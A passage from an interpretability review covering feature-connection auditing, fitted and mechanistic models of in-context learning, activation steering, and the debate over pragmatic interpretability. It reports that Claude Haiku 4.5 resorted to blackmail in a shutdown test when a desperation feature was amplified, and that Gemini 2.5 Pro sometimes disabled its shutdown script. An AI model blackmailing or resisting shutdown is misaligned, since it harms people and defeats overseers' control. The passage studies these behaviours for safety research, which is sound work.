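With the usual descriptions, Claude did only a little better than guessing. Adding the connections improved the rank from 0.446 to 0.355. In a group of five, that would move the right feature from an average place of 2.8 to 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. The gain is small, and ten groups are too few to be confident that it would hold up. The connections also gave Claude more text, so a useful control would be to add the connections of an unrelated feature and see whether any of the gain remains.

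The method also succeeded in one case outside this test. The task was to find which of several features related to desperation could make Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a fictional scenario where it faces shutdown. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one candidate had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Of the candidates, only that one produced blackmail when strengthened. This is a single case, but auditors have to make this kind of choice, and the usual feature descriptions were little help in making it.

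### A small model of learning from a prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers have built both mechanistically grounded and fitted models of it, so we can compare their predictions.

The best-known mechanism is the induction circuit, which continues "A B … A" with "B". An attention head in one layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "B" also holds information about "A". At the second "A", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to the position that holds information about an earlier "A" and copies the token there, which is "B". According to Barez and colleagues, ablations show that induction heads support in-context learning in small attention-only networks, but the mechanism is more complex in larger ones.

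In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) studied a network with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a classifier. Each prompt contains eight labelled items followed by a target item, which the network must label. The network can memorise the label for each class of item, or it can find an item in the prompt similar to the target and copy its label. Only the second strategy works for new classes, and the network learns it suddenly after a long period of slow progress.

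Reddy replaced the two attention layers with a model that has three parameters. The first, which I will write as *p*, controls how strongly each token attends to the one before it:

attention to the previous token = *e*ᵖ / (*e*ᵖ + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of other tokens it could attend to. With *n* = 8, the share is 11% when *p* = 0 and 95% when *p* = 5. The second parameter controls how strongly the target attends to labels that carry a copy of a similar item, and the third controls how strongly it attends to labels in general.

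The model learned these parameters by training on the task, as the full network did. Reddy did not fit them to the full network's outputs, so any resemblance between the two is informative. The small model showed the same sudden jump, even when Reddy fixed the third parameter at 0, which counts against the idea that the network must first learn to attend to labels in general. The other two parameters were enough to reproduce how the full network's strategy depends on properties of its training data, such as the number of classes and how often a class repeats within a prompt.

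A further simplification produced a prediction about training. There are 32 possible labels, but only eight appear in a prompt. During the slow period the network learns to guess one of those eight, which raises its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8 and seems to prepare the classifier for the jump. If the prompt contained every possible label, this guessing would not improve accuracy, so the network should often fail to learn the in-context strategy. Reddy tested this in the full network, which learned the strategy reliably when there were more labels than the prompt contained, and unreliably when the numbers were equal.

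The model also implies that if a researcher forces the first layer to spread its attention evenly, labels will no longer carry a clear copy of their items, and the network should fail on new classes while still recognising memorised ones. But the model describes attention patterns and not the weights that produce them, so it can't predict the effect of changing one of those weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) calls it "phenomenological", a word that philosophers usually reserve for models without a mechanism. Reddy cautions that larger networks may work differently. Other researchers saw a 12-layer transformer acquire in-context learning and later lose it, which never happened in Reddy's simulations.

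### Predicting outputs without the weights

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues can account for that loss with a model that has no variable for any component (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). They trained transformers on mixtures of tasks and compared the transformers' outputs with those of two ideal strategies. The memorising strategy assumes that every prompt comes from one of the training tasks, while the generalising strategy assumes that it could come from any task of the same kind.

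One of their settings involves drawing coloured balls from urns. Suppose the training data contain only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and a prompt shows seven red balls out of ten. Under the memorising strategy, the balls almost certainly came from the first urn, so the next ball has about a 90% chance of being red. The generalising strategy allows any mixture. If all mixtures are equally likely beforehand, the chance of red is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%.

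The model's prediction is a weighted average of the two:

output = *σ*(*η*) · memorising + (1 − *σ*(*η*)) · generalising  
*η* = *γN*^(1−*α*) · Δ*L* − *C*

The function *σ* turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. *N* is the amount of training, and Δ*L* is how much better the memorising strategy predicts the training data. *C* is a penalty for the memorising strategy's greater complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data each strategy needs. A third parameter, *β*, sets how fast the penalty grows with complexity. Early in training, *C* outweighs the first term and the network generalises. As *N* grows, the first term overtakes *C* and the network switches to memorising. With more tasks to memorise, *C* is larger and the switch comes later.

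Wurgaft and colleagues fitted *α*, *β* and *γ* to the outputs from some combinations of training time and number of tasks, then predicted the outputs for others. Across many versions of the experiment, the predictions had an average *R*² of 0.97 in a regression setting and a rank correlation of 0.97 with the network's outputs in the urn setting. In a classification setting, they agreed with the network 92% of the time. The model also predicted that the time until the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The observed switches fit this prediction, although the last two deviated from it.

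That is a remarkable result for a model with three parameters, and it shows that predicting behaviour under new training conditions doesn't require mechanistic grounding. But the prompts still came from the tasks the networks had trained on, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave unfamiliar prompts to future work. The model's predictive power supports the claim that the outputs behave like a mixture of two strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that it also supports the model's faithfulness, but it can't show that some part of the network computes either strategy, and the model doesn't predict what would happen if an attention head were removed.

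### Adding an intervention to a fitted model

A fitted model can predict an intervention if the data include it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined examples in the prompt with steering along a chosen direction. They used questions that ask whether the network agrees with a statement, and examples answered in the manner of a persona, such as a psychopath. Their model has four parameters:

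log odds of the persona's answer = *a·m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

Here *m* is the strength of the steering and *N* is now the number of examples. Steering acts as a shift in the network's initial inclination, and each example adds evidence, with diminishing returns. The persona takes over when the total passes 0. Suppose *a* = 2, *b* = −6, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5. Without steering, the total reaches 0 when √*N* = 6, which is 36 examples. With *m* = 1 it reaches 0 when √*N* = 4, which is 16 examples, and with *m* = −1 it takes 64.

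In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the network's behaviour. The predicted and actual crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. Predicting the crossover matters for safety because attackers can fill a long prompt with harmful examples, and the network's behaviour may change abruptly once they include enough of them.

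The held-out strengths came from the same range as the others, so this tests interpolation. The relation broke down at large strengths, and steering had no clear effect in the language model Phi-4-mini-instruct. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, which the equation does not explain. The equation also fits averages over many questions better than individual answers. A researcher would have to measure the effect again for a different direction or layer.

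| Model | Source of its parameters | What it predicts | What it can't predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy | Training on the same task as the network | How training data affect the strategy, and what each attention step contributes | The loss of in-context learning, and mechanisms that larger networks may use |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Network outputs in some training conditions | Outputs in other training conditions, including the switch to memorising | The effect of changing any component |
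| Bigelow and colleagues | Average outputs at several steering strengths | Joint effect of examples and steering within the tested range | Other directions and layers, or very strong steering |

Nobody has run the three models on the same network, so the table doesn't rank them. Only Reddy's model offers any evidence for the claim that a particular attention step causes in-context learning. The equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted is more useful for predicting how many examples will change a chatbot's behaviour.

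### Usefulness as the measure

Some researchers conclude that the field should focus less on mechanisms and more on results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now starts from a goal, such as detecting a network that is secretly working against its developers, and picks a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's networks that should track progress towards that goal. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first and using complicated ones only when those fail. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, similarly want to judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible.

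The DeepMind team's main evidence is its own disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a small number of features, but it learned much more from proxy tasks. For example, it expected probes built on interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. The team still finds the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

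Another of its examples needed no access to the network's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the network's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the network always complied. The team could therefore explain the behaviour with little effort by intervening on the prompt instead of a component.

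Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They count the autoencoder probes' failure as an example, because the training data did not determine which features would carry over. They also cite edits that revert when someone rephrases the question and steering that goes wrong on new kinds of input, though each method worked where its developers tested it.

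Common scores for features have the same weakness, as the high scores on random transformers showed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

The DeepMind team accepts part of this. It warns that a lie detector might catch only a network that writes "I should lie now" and miss real deception, and it advises researchers to test on different data. It also accepts falsifiable predictions from a hypothesis about the network as proxy tasks, which would include the tests by Huang and colleagues. The remaining disagreement is about inputs that no proxy task covers. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions under which a result would carry over, so they can check them before relying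 on the result. This is good advice, but for large language models such assumptions are often hard to verify, and a developer may need a monitor before anyone has verified them.

Leo Gao defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on, and that researchers are making progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. The experiments in this section give that argument some support, but they don't require a complete account of any network. Huang and colleagues knew only a few variables per task, and the colour-code experiment needed only a list of the features that one feature feeds.

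The failed autoencoder probes are also weak evidence against grounding. Autoencoder training doesn't test whether a feature affects the output, so we can infer little from their failure about the locations that Huang and colleagues chose by intervening.

For the price-range task, a developer who compared methods only on familiar prompts would have picked the last-token probe, which did badly once the currency changed. A pragmatist would recommend testing on shifted prompts. The algorithm helps the developer choose which ones, because it has no variable for the currency and so implies that changing the currency sign should make no difference.
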